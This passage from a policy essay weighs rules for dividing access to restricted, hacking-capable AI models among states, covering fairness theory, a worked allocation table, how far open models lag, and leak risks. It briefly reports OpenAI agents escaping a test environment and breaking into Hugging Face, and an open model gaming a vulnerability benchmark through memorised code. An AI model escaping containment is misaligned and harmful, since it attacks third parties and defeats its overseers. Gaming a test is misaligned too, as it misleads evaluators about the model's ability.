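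Governments might also neglect their defences if weakness brought them earlier access. Critics of the Fair Priority Model could similarly complain that it rewarded countries that had handled the pandemic badly. Emanuel and colleagues replied that allocation should prevent future harm rather than punish past mistakes, especially since the people in danger often had little say in their governments' decisions. That is a good reason to protect a badly run hospital the first time. If the government could have repaired the flaws found then but chose not to, the allocator could send engineers before granting more access.

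### Waiting for an open model

Another objection is that poor states would do better with openly available models, even if these arrive later. The Indian Express' *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, an opinion column written before India gained access to Mythos, argues for models that India can run and adapt itself, so that its security does not depend on a model that American policy could take away. The June restrictions on foreign users soon showed that this risk was real. The column adds that most successful attacks use known flaws that nobody has patched, so a country may gain more from patching flaws promptly than from the best model for finding them.

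It cites evidence that open models can already do much of this work. Aisle, a cybersecurity firm, reproduced many of Mythos's publicised findings with smaller and cheaper open models. This is easier than making the findings first, but researchers also used a group of open models to find ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also lists wider participation by developing regions as a benefit of releasing model weights openly, but cautions that such benefits do not settle whether a developer should release a particular frontier model. If the model is good at hacking, criminals would get it on the same day as hospitals. A hospital with two computer technicians would probably not fix its security flaws before criminals exploited them. A few weeks of early access or outside help might give it time to do so.

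The harm from waiting depends on the kind of need. Money can make up for some of the harvest a farmer loses when better crop advice comes six months late, but it cannot compensate a patient who dies because an attack shut down an intensive care unit. Poverty is therefore a strong reason for cheap, lasting access to ordinary models, but a hospital that cannot defend itself has a stronger claim to early help.

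## Equal or population-based shares for every state

A need-based rule depends on measurements that governments may distort and that an allocator may have to keep secret. Equal division requires much less information, but the allocator still has to decide whether to count states or people. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and India has more than 1.4 billion, so if every UN member got the same amount of access, each Tuvaluan would have over 100,000 times as much as each Indian. Population-based shares would remove that disparity, but Tuvalu's share would probably be too small to be of any use.

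Under either rule, states would divide a quantity of use, such as computing time on a restricted model.

### Counting states

The case for giving each state an equal share starts from sovereign equality, which the UN Charter recognises. No government has legal authority over another, so none is entitled to rank the others' claims, and only an equal division avoids ranking them.

Sovereign equality alone does not justify equal shares of access. It concerns legal standing, such as the right to make treaties. Norway and Chad are equally sovereign, but nobody infers that Chad owns half of their combined oil. Defenders of equal shares need a further reason to treat a model built by an American company as something states hold in common.

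A treaty could provide a reason for equal shares. If every state promised not to train a frontier model and let inspectors check, each would give up the same legal freedom and could ask for the same share in return. France would give up more than Chad today, but the promise would also bind Chad's future governments, which may be much richer.

States have made a similar arrangement for satellites in geostationary orbit, which each stay above one point on the equator and must keep some distance apart if they use the same frequencies. In 1988 the members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, agreed to reserve at least one orbital position for every member, for use with certain frequencies, whether or not it could launch a satellite. But no state had built the orbit, so none had to give up something it had paid for. Many of the reserved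 positions have stayed empty.

A more practical argument for equal shares is that some of the software the model would search comes in roughly one copy per country, such as a tax system or a central bank's payment system. India has about 1,800 times as many people as Bhutan, but its central bank does not have 1,800 times as much code to search. This is a good reason to guarantee every state some minimum level of access, but a weaker reason for equal shares throughout, because the number of hospitals and power stations rises with population.

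Counting states also requires a list of states. Taiwan has 23 million people but isn't a UN member, so it would get nothing under a rule that used the UN's list.

Governments that appeal to equality in AI debates have mostly asked for a say in the rules. In September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI in the UN's annual debate, up from five in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere. *Minding the AI Power Gap* (Gruver-Barr and LaForge, 2023) had also argued for more equal participation in governing AI.

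Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reported a call for equal access for the Global South at a conference in Shanghai in July. In September the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for wider access to AI resources, according to ITWeb's *Balancing the AI revolution*. Neither call included a formula for dividing access.

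A state can have a vote without an account, or vice versa. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants a different kind of control, the ability to switch AI off. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, she would buy AI only if her government had that ability.

### Counting people

The case for population-based shares starts from the equal worth of people. On this view, governments matter because of what they do for people, so giving Iceland as much access as India would give one Icelander the same weight as more than 3,000 Indians.

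*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) suggests another reason to give every state a share. It asks whether citizens have a claim to AI systems because developers built them from knowledge that the public produced, and points out that the European Union's AI Act creates no right of access. If the claim is sound, it should extend across borders, because the knowledge came from many countries. Basing shares on population would also spare an allocator the hopeless task of measuring how much each country's writing had contributed to a model.

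Another argument comes from democratic theory. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that one person, one vote seems fair partly because citizens bring roughly equal powers of thought to a decision, and that unequal access to frontier models challenges this assumption. The argument might extend to diplomacy, where a delegation with the best model could analyse a draft treaty faster than the others. But it would then support giving every delegation the same access, and so equal shares for states rather than shares based on population.

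A population rule would give China and India together about 35% of the units. The United States would get about 4%, far below its share of the world's AI computing capacity. This might be reasonable for a model that helps nurses or teachers, but for a hacking model it would give more than a sixth of all use to the home state's main rival.

Counting people is also difficult. The Democratic Republic of the Congo last held a census in 1984. Nigerians have disputed their census results for decades, partly because population affects how much federal money each Nigerian state receives. An allocator could use the UN's estimates instead, but tying AI access to them would give governments a new reason to dispute them.

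### Broome's account of fairness

The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness shows where supporters of these rules disagree. He defines a claim to a good as a duty owed to the person who would receive it, which excludes other reasons for giving it to her, such as the benefit to everyone else. In his view, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate this with two invented cases. In the first, Romeo has 40 left but owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60. The claims differ in amount but are equally strong, because he owes both debts in the same way. He treats both creditors fairly by repaying half of each debt, 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio. In the second, Anna has worked one day a week on a joint project worth 20, and Beta has worked three. Both have a claim on the 20, but Beta's is three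 times as strong, so Anna should get 5 and Beta 15.

States that want access to the same pool of *T* units are in Anna and Beta's position. If *s* is the strength of one state's claim and *S* the sum of all the strengths, its fair share is

*T* × *s* ÷ *S*

Broome's formula produces equal shares if *s* is 1 for every state, and population shares if *s* is each state's population. It becomes a need rule if *s* is the number of people a state cannot protect, and a contribution rule if *s* is the money the state paid. Two governments could therefore both accept the formula and still disagree about what gives a state a claim.

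The theory does count against some rules, such as a short list of recipients that leaves most states with nothing. Broome holds that weaker claims must get some satisfaction and not simply be overridden by stronger ones, so such a list is fair only if the excluded states have no claim at all. That is hard to believe of a country with undefended hospitals.

But fairness in this sense is purely comparative. Romeo would be just as fair if he paid his creditors 5 and 15, or paid neither anything. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome treats satisfying claims as a separate moral duty, which can outweigh fairness. A doctor who cannot treat every patient should still treat some, even though treating none would be more equal.

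Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, objects to leaving the duty to give claimants what they are owed out of fairness. Wintein and Heilmann include this duty and give it priority over satisfying claims proportionally when the two conflict. The dispute matters if the US government refuses a model to every foreign government alike. Under Broome's principle, those governments have no complaint about how they were treated relative to one another. Under Wintein and Heilmann's, any government that was owed access could complain that it did not receive it.

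For goods that lose most of their value when divided, Broome recommends a lottery in which those with stronger claims get better chances. He considers this second best, because the claimants have fair chances but only one gets the good. It is fairer than simply choosing a winner, but less fair than giving the good to nobody. Piller notes that two competing states might rather have a prestigious project go to neither of them than hold a lottery with equal odds. Rivals could easily feel the same way about a hacking model.

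The philosopher Brad Hooker finds weighted lotteries implausible. If you need a medicine to save your life and I need it to save my little finger, he sees no reason to give me even one chance in a thousand. Piller agrees about such cases but thinks Broome can also accept this, because the unfairness if the weaker claim won would be so large. When two claims are nearly equal, Piller thinks a lottery is right. An allocator could therefore serve a state whose hospitals expect an attack before one that wants help drafting its budget, and draw lots only among states in similar danger.

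An auction for access would be simpler than a lottery, but Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, prefers a lottery when claims are equal because it keeps out unjust influences. The obvious one here is a state's wealth. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that equal chances are not enough, and that losers must also be able to be told truthfully that they could easily have won. A government that lost a draw held inside an American agency could not check this, so the draw would have to be public.

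### Symmetric access by treaty

Under one proposed treaty, states would put all the most powerful AI chips into a limited number of computing centres under international supervision, and every party would have "symmetric access rights". The Millennium Project (2023), a network of futures researchers, credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports an online survey from November and December 2023 in which people rated the expected effectiveness of this treaty and four other ways of governing AGI. Of the treaty's 180 ratings, about 42% were high or very high, 36% were low or very low, and 23% were 50/50. It came fourth of the five. The most popular option, in which a body of governments, companies and other groups would work with specialised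 AI systems, got 51%.

These figures are weak evidence about equal shares. The network recruited the participants itself and deliberately looked beyond AI experts. It asked them how effective the treaty would be, not whether it would be fair. It also combined two ideas in one question, so a respondent who liked international computing centres but disliked equal rights could not say so.

The comments are more informative. Respondents worried that the centres would attract hackers, that developers would lose the profits that pay for new models, and that states outside the treaty would build their own. One objected that anyone with a high-end gaming computer can develop AI. That is true of small models but much less of a problem for frontier models, because a leading computing cluster costs billions of dollars.

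The survey question did not define "symmetric", which could mean the same number of units for every state, the same number for every person, or only the same price and conditions. Intelsat charged everyone the same rate, and under that kind of symmetry a rich state could still use a hundred times as much as a poor one. International centres would, however, protect users from the danger that foreign customers faced in June 2026, because no home state could order a company to close users' accounts. A country that hosted a centre might still seize it.

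A more modest proposal came from a UN-backed summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants suggested giving countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Every state would then have a minimum amount of computing power on which it could run open models, but it would still need Anthropic's consent, and probably Washington's, to run Mythos.

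Berliner Zeitung reports that the summit's declaration also contains no firm funding commitments. The UN is seeking about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to help countries build AI capacity. Even if the fund spent all of that on computing power, it would cover only about a seventh of the cost of the $20.6 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028.

Pooling computing power also gives new influence to whoever writes the rules for using it, as *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* points out. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (2026) describes how organisations that run quantum computers, which are also scarce, allocate access through their policies and application procedures. These also reflect export controls and suppliers' terms. A state with an equal right to a regional pool could similarly lose much of that right if, for instance, applications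 required a security certificate that it couldn't afford.

### A government's share and its people

Under a population rule, each state's share depends on how many people live there, but the access goes to their government. A ruler with 100 million subjects would get ten times as much as a ruler with 10 million, and could use all of it to break into dissidents' phones. This objection applies more strongly to population shares than to equal shares per state, because the only reason to base shares on population is that access is supposed to help the people counted.

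Wintein and Heilmann distinguish group claims from individual claims. Anna and Beta together have a claim to the whole 20 that their project earned. A trustee who paid all of it to Anna would satisfy the group's claim but leave Beta with nothing. An allocator could likewise give a country exactly its share while most of its people got no benefit.

Well-meaning governments may also struggle. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones, according to World Bank figures in Rediff's *World Bank* (2026). ChatGPT had a free version, so subscription prices cannot explain the whole gap. In July 2026, a UN scientific panel warned that access to AI tools does not by itself bring equal benefit, as UNN's *ООН предупреждает, что ИИ может усилить глобальное неравенство* reported.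 It also said that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to evaluate frontier models.

The economists Daniel Björkegren, David Lagakos and Mitchell VanVuren give a pessimistic estimate, which a Czech columnist describes in e15's *Nerovnost není chudoba. Proč AI rozvojovému světu pomůže, i když bohatí utečou*. In half of their scenarios, AI widens the income gap between rich and poor countries by at least 40%, and subsidising computing power for the poorer ones is extremely inefficient. Only a faster spread of knowledge, technology and management methods makes much difference. The economist Tyler Cowen replied that the model assumes AI will make legal services much cheaper in Africa but will not help its farmers at all. The estimate also concerns income, so it could miss other benefits, such as lives saved by using a month of access to find flaws in hospital software.

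For ordinary development, though, a share of a frontier model may be a poor use of money. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the same UN panel said in November that countries can use existing systems or adapt open models. The panel also said that data can be reused most widely but receives little investment. A government might do more with a good collection of medical records in local languages than with a few hours of access to Mythos.

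An allocator could avoid some of these problems by giving accounts directly to hospitals, utilities and universities, but the two grounds for equal treatment conflict over whether it should. Respect for sovereign states is a reason to let the government decide who uses the country's share, while respect for persons is a reason to bypass a government that would waste or abuse it.

Another option is to let states rent out units they cannot use. Tonga claimed 16 orbital positions for satellites at the end of the 1980s and rented some of those it kept to foreign companies. A poor government might well prefer the income, but rich states would end up with most of the access, and a government might rent to a customer that the allocator had refused. The allocator could instead buy back unused units at a fixed price and redistribute them.

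### One hundred units among five states

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. Five states want monthly access to a restricted model, and there are 100 units to divide. State A is the home state and C is its ally. A and B hold permanent seats on the Security Council. A paid for 70% of the computing capacity and C paid for 30%.

| State | Population (millions) | Proportion without protection | People without protection (millions) |
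|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| B | 1,400 | 20% | 280 |
| C | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| D | 1,100 | 50% | 550 |
| E | 100 | 90% | 90 |

The need rule divides the units in proportion to the number of unprotected people in each state, who total one billion across the five states. The rule that puts the home state first doesn't specify a split, so this example assumes that A takes 80 units and leaves 20 for C. A mixed rule gives every state 15 units and divides the remaining 25 by need. D, for example, gets 15 + 25 × 550 ÷ 1,000 = 28.75 units.

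| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | States with at least 15 | States with at least 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent seats | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Home state and ally | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Need | 6 | 28 | 2 | 55 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Population | 10 | 46.7 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 2 | 2 |
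| Floor plus need | 16.5 | 22 | 15.5 | 28.75 | 17.25 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose a state needs at least 15 units, because fewer would not finish a search of even one hospital network. Equal shares and the floor then give all five states enough, while every other rule gives only two states enough. Nine in ten people in State E lack protection, but its population is so small that even the need rule gives it only 9 units, too few to use.

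Counting the states served, however, favours rules that treat states alike. The need and population rules both serve B and D, which have 2.5 billion of the 3 billion people and 83% of those without protection. The contribution rule also serves two states, but they have only 400 million people.

The floor leaves D with a much smaller allocation than the 55 units it would get under the pure need rule. C gets nearly 15 times as many units per unprotected person as D. This gap is defensible if every state must search much the same set of central systems before it can protect anybody, but hard to defend if the work is mainly checking hospitals one by one, since D has far more of them.

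A floor can also be combined with other rules. If the last 25 units were divided by contribution instead of need, A would get 32.5, C 22.5 and the others 15 each, so all five could still use the model and the states that contributed would get more than the rest. But a compromise without a high enough floor can leave some states with too little to use the model. Dividing the units half equally and half by population, as Forethought does with its reserved equity, would have this effect on C and E, which would get 11.7 units each.

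If each state needs 25 units, equal shares of 20 are of no use to any of them, and the pool can support only four of the five states at a time. A public lottery for the four places would give each state an 80% chance of receiving 25 units, or 20 on average. Taking turns would be better where the need continues, because no state would lose out permanently. Over five months, each state could receive 25 units a month for four months and sit out one. It would get 100 units in total, the same as under equal monthly shares, but in a more useful form.

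The order of the turns still matters. Missing the first month is worse than missing the fifth, because attackers may already have a similar model in the first month, while by the fifth the state's engineers have a list of flaws to repair. The states could draw lots for the order and, following Broome, give E a smaller chance of missing the first month because its claim is stronger.

All of this depends on having few states and a large pool, because the minimum shares together cannot exceed the total. With 193 UN members, each state's minimum can be at most about 0.52% of the pool. If a state needed 1% of the pool to do useful work, at most 100 states could have access at once, and the rest would have to wait or share an allowance with their neighbours.

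The example assumes that the pool stays the same size under any rule. If A stopped paying because it disliked equal shares, and capacity fell in proportion, 30 units would remain and each state would get six. The example also assumes, unrealistically, that every state needs the same minimum and that every government passes the benefit on to its people.

The biggest simplification is the assumption that all five states are equally safe recipients. If B is A's adversary, the population rule gives B 46.7 units that it could use to look for weaknesses in A's networks. B would worry that A could do the same with the 80 units it keeps when the home state comes first.

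## What withholding access gains, and for how long

A home state can refuse to share its best model if it fears what a rival would do with it. Defenders of narrow access say this gives trusted companies and agencies time to repair their systems before attackers have a similar model, and keeps a dangerous capability from spreading through careless or hostile recipients. But the home state does not control how long the delay lasts. Once another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, refusing access to the original protects very little.

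### How far behind the open models are

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. They did the study for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

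The method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of their scores. If the open model has to score higher outright, the average gap grows to six months. Edwards and Emberson say the true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes hold back their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

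In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two Chinese open models with older closed models on hacking alone. The two models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that might take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they have no defenders. For open models from most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

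These figures give the age of the closed model that an open one now equals, not the time an open model will need to equal today's best. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on another general index, but GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index when Anthropic's Fable 5 already had 60. AISI likewise warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. The blogger Zvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, accepts a range of four to seven months only if one ignores Mythos-class models.

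Later tests give some idea of how hard that jump is to repeat. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its American counterpart, asked models to turn 41 known Chrome flaws into working attacks. The best closed models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Yet in one of its ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack, which GLM-5.2 had not done.

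Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August, and people disagree about how good it is at hacking. Lee and Barry (2026) used a hacking version of Epoch's index to estimate that open-weight models are 6-7 months behind closed ones (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If they counted back from August, GLM-5.3 equalled the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, which would mean open models took about five months to catch up with Mythos (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

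Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed it at exploiting them. A model may have seen known vulnerabilities in training. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, the security company Irregular found that remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). Irregular has also seen closed models rely on remembered code.

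| Estimate | Open model and type of test | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best available, general index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

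A government planning its defences could reasonably assume that withholding access gains about six months, and somewhat longer for the hardest attacks. The gap may already be smaller for some tasks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* described in November a test by the company Vals in which a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of its objectives in two simulated networks. A DeepSeek model achieved 73% at a fraction of the cost.

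China does not have to wait for open weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Business Standard reports that China's commerce ministry has discussed export limits on the country's best models. Such limits would make criminals and poorer states wait longer for an open model, but not Chinese agencies. American refusals therefore delay Peru more than they delay China, the rival that American officials worry about most.

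### What a few months can repair

Six months is plenty of time to patch a browser. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It can also deliver fixes quickly. After an earlier Anthropic model found 22 flaws in Firefox, Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users in one release, according to Anthropic. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

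Hospitals and factories are slower to install patches. Some of their equipment works only with an old version of the software, and installing a patch may require switching off a machine that people need. The security firm Hacktron also cites a lack of resources, and says some systems stay vulnerable for months or years (*php2shell*). In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry malware used the same flaw to disrupt about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England.

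Suppose the head start lasts *H* months and an owner with access needs *R* months to find and repair the flaws in a system. An owner who has the model from the beginning is exposed for *R* − *H* months after attackers catch up, or not at all if *R* is shorter than *H*. An owner who gets the model only when attackers do is exposed for all *R* months. Excluding an owner from early access therefore adds *R* or *H* months of exposure, whichever is shorter.

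If early access gives defenders a six-month head start, a browser company that needs two months to secure its systems avoids exposure entirely. A hospital network that needs 18 months is exposed for 12 months with early access and 18 without it. Early access can't make the hospital network safe in time, but it reduces the network's exposure by six months, compared with two for the browser company.

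Other people's repairs can also put the hospital in more danger, because attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was. Anthropic reports that Mythos built eight working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in, from 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Attackers can now do some of this with an open model. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox through flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to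 protect people who update late, but attackers can still learn a good deal from the fix itself.

If the number of patches doubles, a hospital in Kenya with two technicians may fall further behind on installing them while attackers learn from each patch.

Some evidence suggests that early access helps those who have it. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a paper that compared 13 large American firms that had access to Mythos with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic does not serve. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or about 36 more per firm each month. The gain was about 40% compared with 26 large firms outside China, which is probably the better guide because those firms are more like the 13. However, Anthropic chose the 13, and the paper counts flaws disclosed rather than systems repaired.

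### Did the open models bring disaster?

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Lambert collected such warnings after the open model GLM-5.3 came out, and argued early in the autumn that it was about as capable as Mythos, that little had visibly changed, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos by accident. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert still largely holds his view but says he is nervous about it, and that "fine" may be the wrong word for a costly and turbulent period of repairs.

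One of the October disclosures, php2shell, affected PHP, a language used by roughly 69% of websites whose server software outsiders can identify. Attackers scanned for vulnerable sites within days, but as of 26 October, Hacktron had seen no convincing public evidence of large-scale break-ins.

Hacktron suspects that open models' limited ability is part of the reason. It gave five models a working version of the exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 failed after more than 20 hours, and the other two open models did not complete the first step. This is one exploit, tested by a firm that sells security, but it makes the quiet autumn hard to interpret. Either Wiblin exaggerated the danger, or nothing terrible happened because the best tools were still limited to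 vetted and monitored users. Hacktron also points out that, whatever the access rules, most stolen data is hard to sell and hackers can go to prison.

### Could the head start grow?

So far the head start looks temporary, with followers eventually catching up. But a developer can use its best model to do AI research. If that produces a better model sooner, and the better model does more of the research, the developer could get further ahead of everyone who lacks the same help. Aarne and Petrie feared that this process could turn a small lead into a permanent one.

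Accelerating progress does not by itself lengthen a leader's head start. Suppose a follower is four months behind and gets the same boost from AI at each stage as the leader did. It then repeats the leader's path four months later. If *x*(*t*) is the leader's capability at month *t*, the follower's is *x*(*t* − 4), so the delay stays at four months. But the difference in capability, *x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − 4), grows for as long as progress keeps speeding up. If AI makes research three times as fast, four months bring as much progress as a year did before, so a delay that was tolerable in 2026 could later decide a war.

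The delay grows only if the follower progresses more slowly than the leader did at the same stage. A chip shortage could slow the follower, since researchers need chips for experiments, and the United States has about five times China's computing capacity. To make the lead permanent, the leader would probably also have to use it, for example to cut off the follower's supplies or sabotage its data centres. Copying shortens the delay, because a follower that can learn from the answers of the leader's AI systems skips some of the research.

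AI has contributed to AI research for some time. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had cut the training time of Gemini, the company's main model, by 1% by finding a faster way to do one of the calculations involved. In September 2026, with much stronger models, Anthropic reported that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. This finding is fairly credible because Anthropic sells AI and would benefit from claiming a larger effect.

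It doesn't rule out a smaller effect that still matters. If AI made the leader 50% faster and gave its followers nothing, the lead would grow by six months of ordinary progress every year. And a company that hasn't yet doubled its pace might do so with its next model.

There is no sign that closed models are pulling rapidly ahead of open ones. Epoch put the average gap at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, while AISI's figure for the gap in hacking fell. But these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. If a developer kept its best model for its own researchers, its lead could grow for months before anyone else could measure it.

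An allocation rule would do little to prevent a permanent lead. A health ministry in Ghana with early access to Mythos would use it to search hospital software for vulnerabilities, not to train a rival model. The research advantage goes first to the developer, which has the model before any state does. A rule meant to prevent such a lead would have to give other developers the model for research and enough chips to use it, which is much more than any government has offered.

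### Misuse, theft and copying

The case for preventing spread involves several dangers that need different safeguards. An approved state might misuse the model, a thief might steal it from that state, or someone might use the model's answers to train another model. The form of access affects all three risks.

| What the state receives | Misuse by the state | Theft from the state | Copying of answers |
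|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Very limited | The thief gets a report | Not possible |
| Testing before release | Testers can keep the flaws they find | The thief gets the findings or a login | Limited by the short period |
| An account on the developer's servers | The developer can log, cap or stop it | A stolen login works until someone closes it | Possible, but large volumes are visible |
| Model weights | Nobody outside can stop it | The thief keeps the model | Unlimited, and nobody outside sees it |

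Vetting a government does not prevent misuse. The Israeli company NSO Group sold Pegasus, a program for spying on phones, to governments for use against criminals and terrorists, and Israel's defence ministry licensed the exports. Researchers and journalists later found that several customers had used it against reporters, lawyers and political opponents. A monitored account would make similar misuse of an AI model easier to notice, provided the developer can read the requests. An intelligence agency is unlikely to allow that, so developers may be least able to monitor the customers who could do the most harm.

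Restricted programmes have lost secrets to theft and leaks whether they had few members or many. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online. The WannaCry attack used an exploit from a single agency, the NSA, whose stolen tools an unknown group had published a month earlier. Spies have come from both allied and home countries. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, joined the Manhattan Project with the British mission, but Theodore Hall, who also spied on the project, was American.

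These cases don't give a leak rate per recipient, and nobody seems to have published one for frontier models. They suggest that the form of access matters more than the number of states. LLaMA's leak was irreversible because researchers had the weights. If Meta had given them accounts instead, it could have closed any that were stolen.

The acceptable risk of admitting another state depends on how many states a leak would harm. Suppose 20 states of equal size have a six-month head start over attackers, their systems need longer than that to repair, and another state asks to join. Admitting it saves it six months of exposure. If this also raises the chance of an immediate leak by 5 percentage points, each of the 20 loses an average of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 months. Their combined loss is six months, equal to the newcomer's gain. With 100 states already inside, the break-even increase in risk falls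 to 1 percentage point. Giving a state the weights could easily add more risk than that, but giving a hospital agency a monitored account probably wouldn't. The calculation leaves out deliberate misuse, which could justify excluding a hostile state even if it never leaked anything.

Copying is harder to blame on approved states. The security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to it. Both American models were on general sale, so denying allies access to Mythos would not have prevented any such copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at the hardest exploits. If so, restriction may be slowing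 the copying of the most dangerous skills, because a developer cannot collect answers from a model it cannot use.

According to Business Standard, Washington's restrictions work only under the "fairly stringent" assumptions that the companies will comply and that nobody will leak or replicate the technology. A rival can also develop the capability independently. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, which required no American partner.

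### Is unequal access the larger danger?

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, rejects the idea that concentration is the safe choice. He told the UN Security Council in September that the "biggest risk" was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", as dpa-AFX (2026) reported. He meant both the gap between defenders and attackers and the lead that a handful of companies and countries have over the rest. He called open-source models important tools for reducing the imbalance.

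His company had recent experience of this. In the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* cites an executive at another technology company, who said Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. The attack started with the developer, not with a careless ally or rogue customer. Keeping the list of recipients short would not have prevented it, and may have left the victim with weaker tools.

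Delangue's business benefits from open models, but his argument doesn't depend on that. It is strongest against excluding defenders and weaker as a case for publishing the weights of a model like Mythos, because criminals would get them on the same day as hospitals, and an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Monitored accounts for hospitals, utilities and software maintainers in many more countries would reduce inequality between states without giving criminals the weights.

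### Evidence that would favour narrow or wide access

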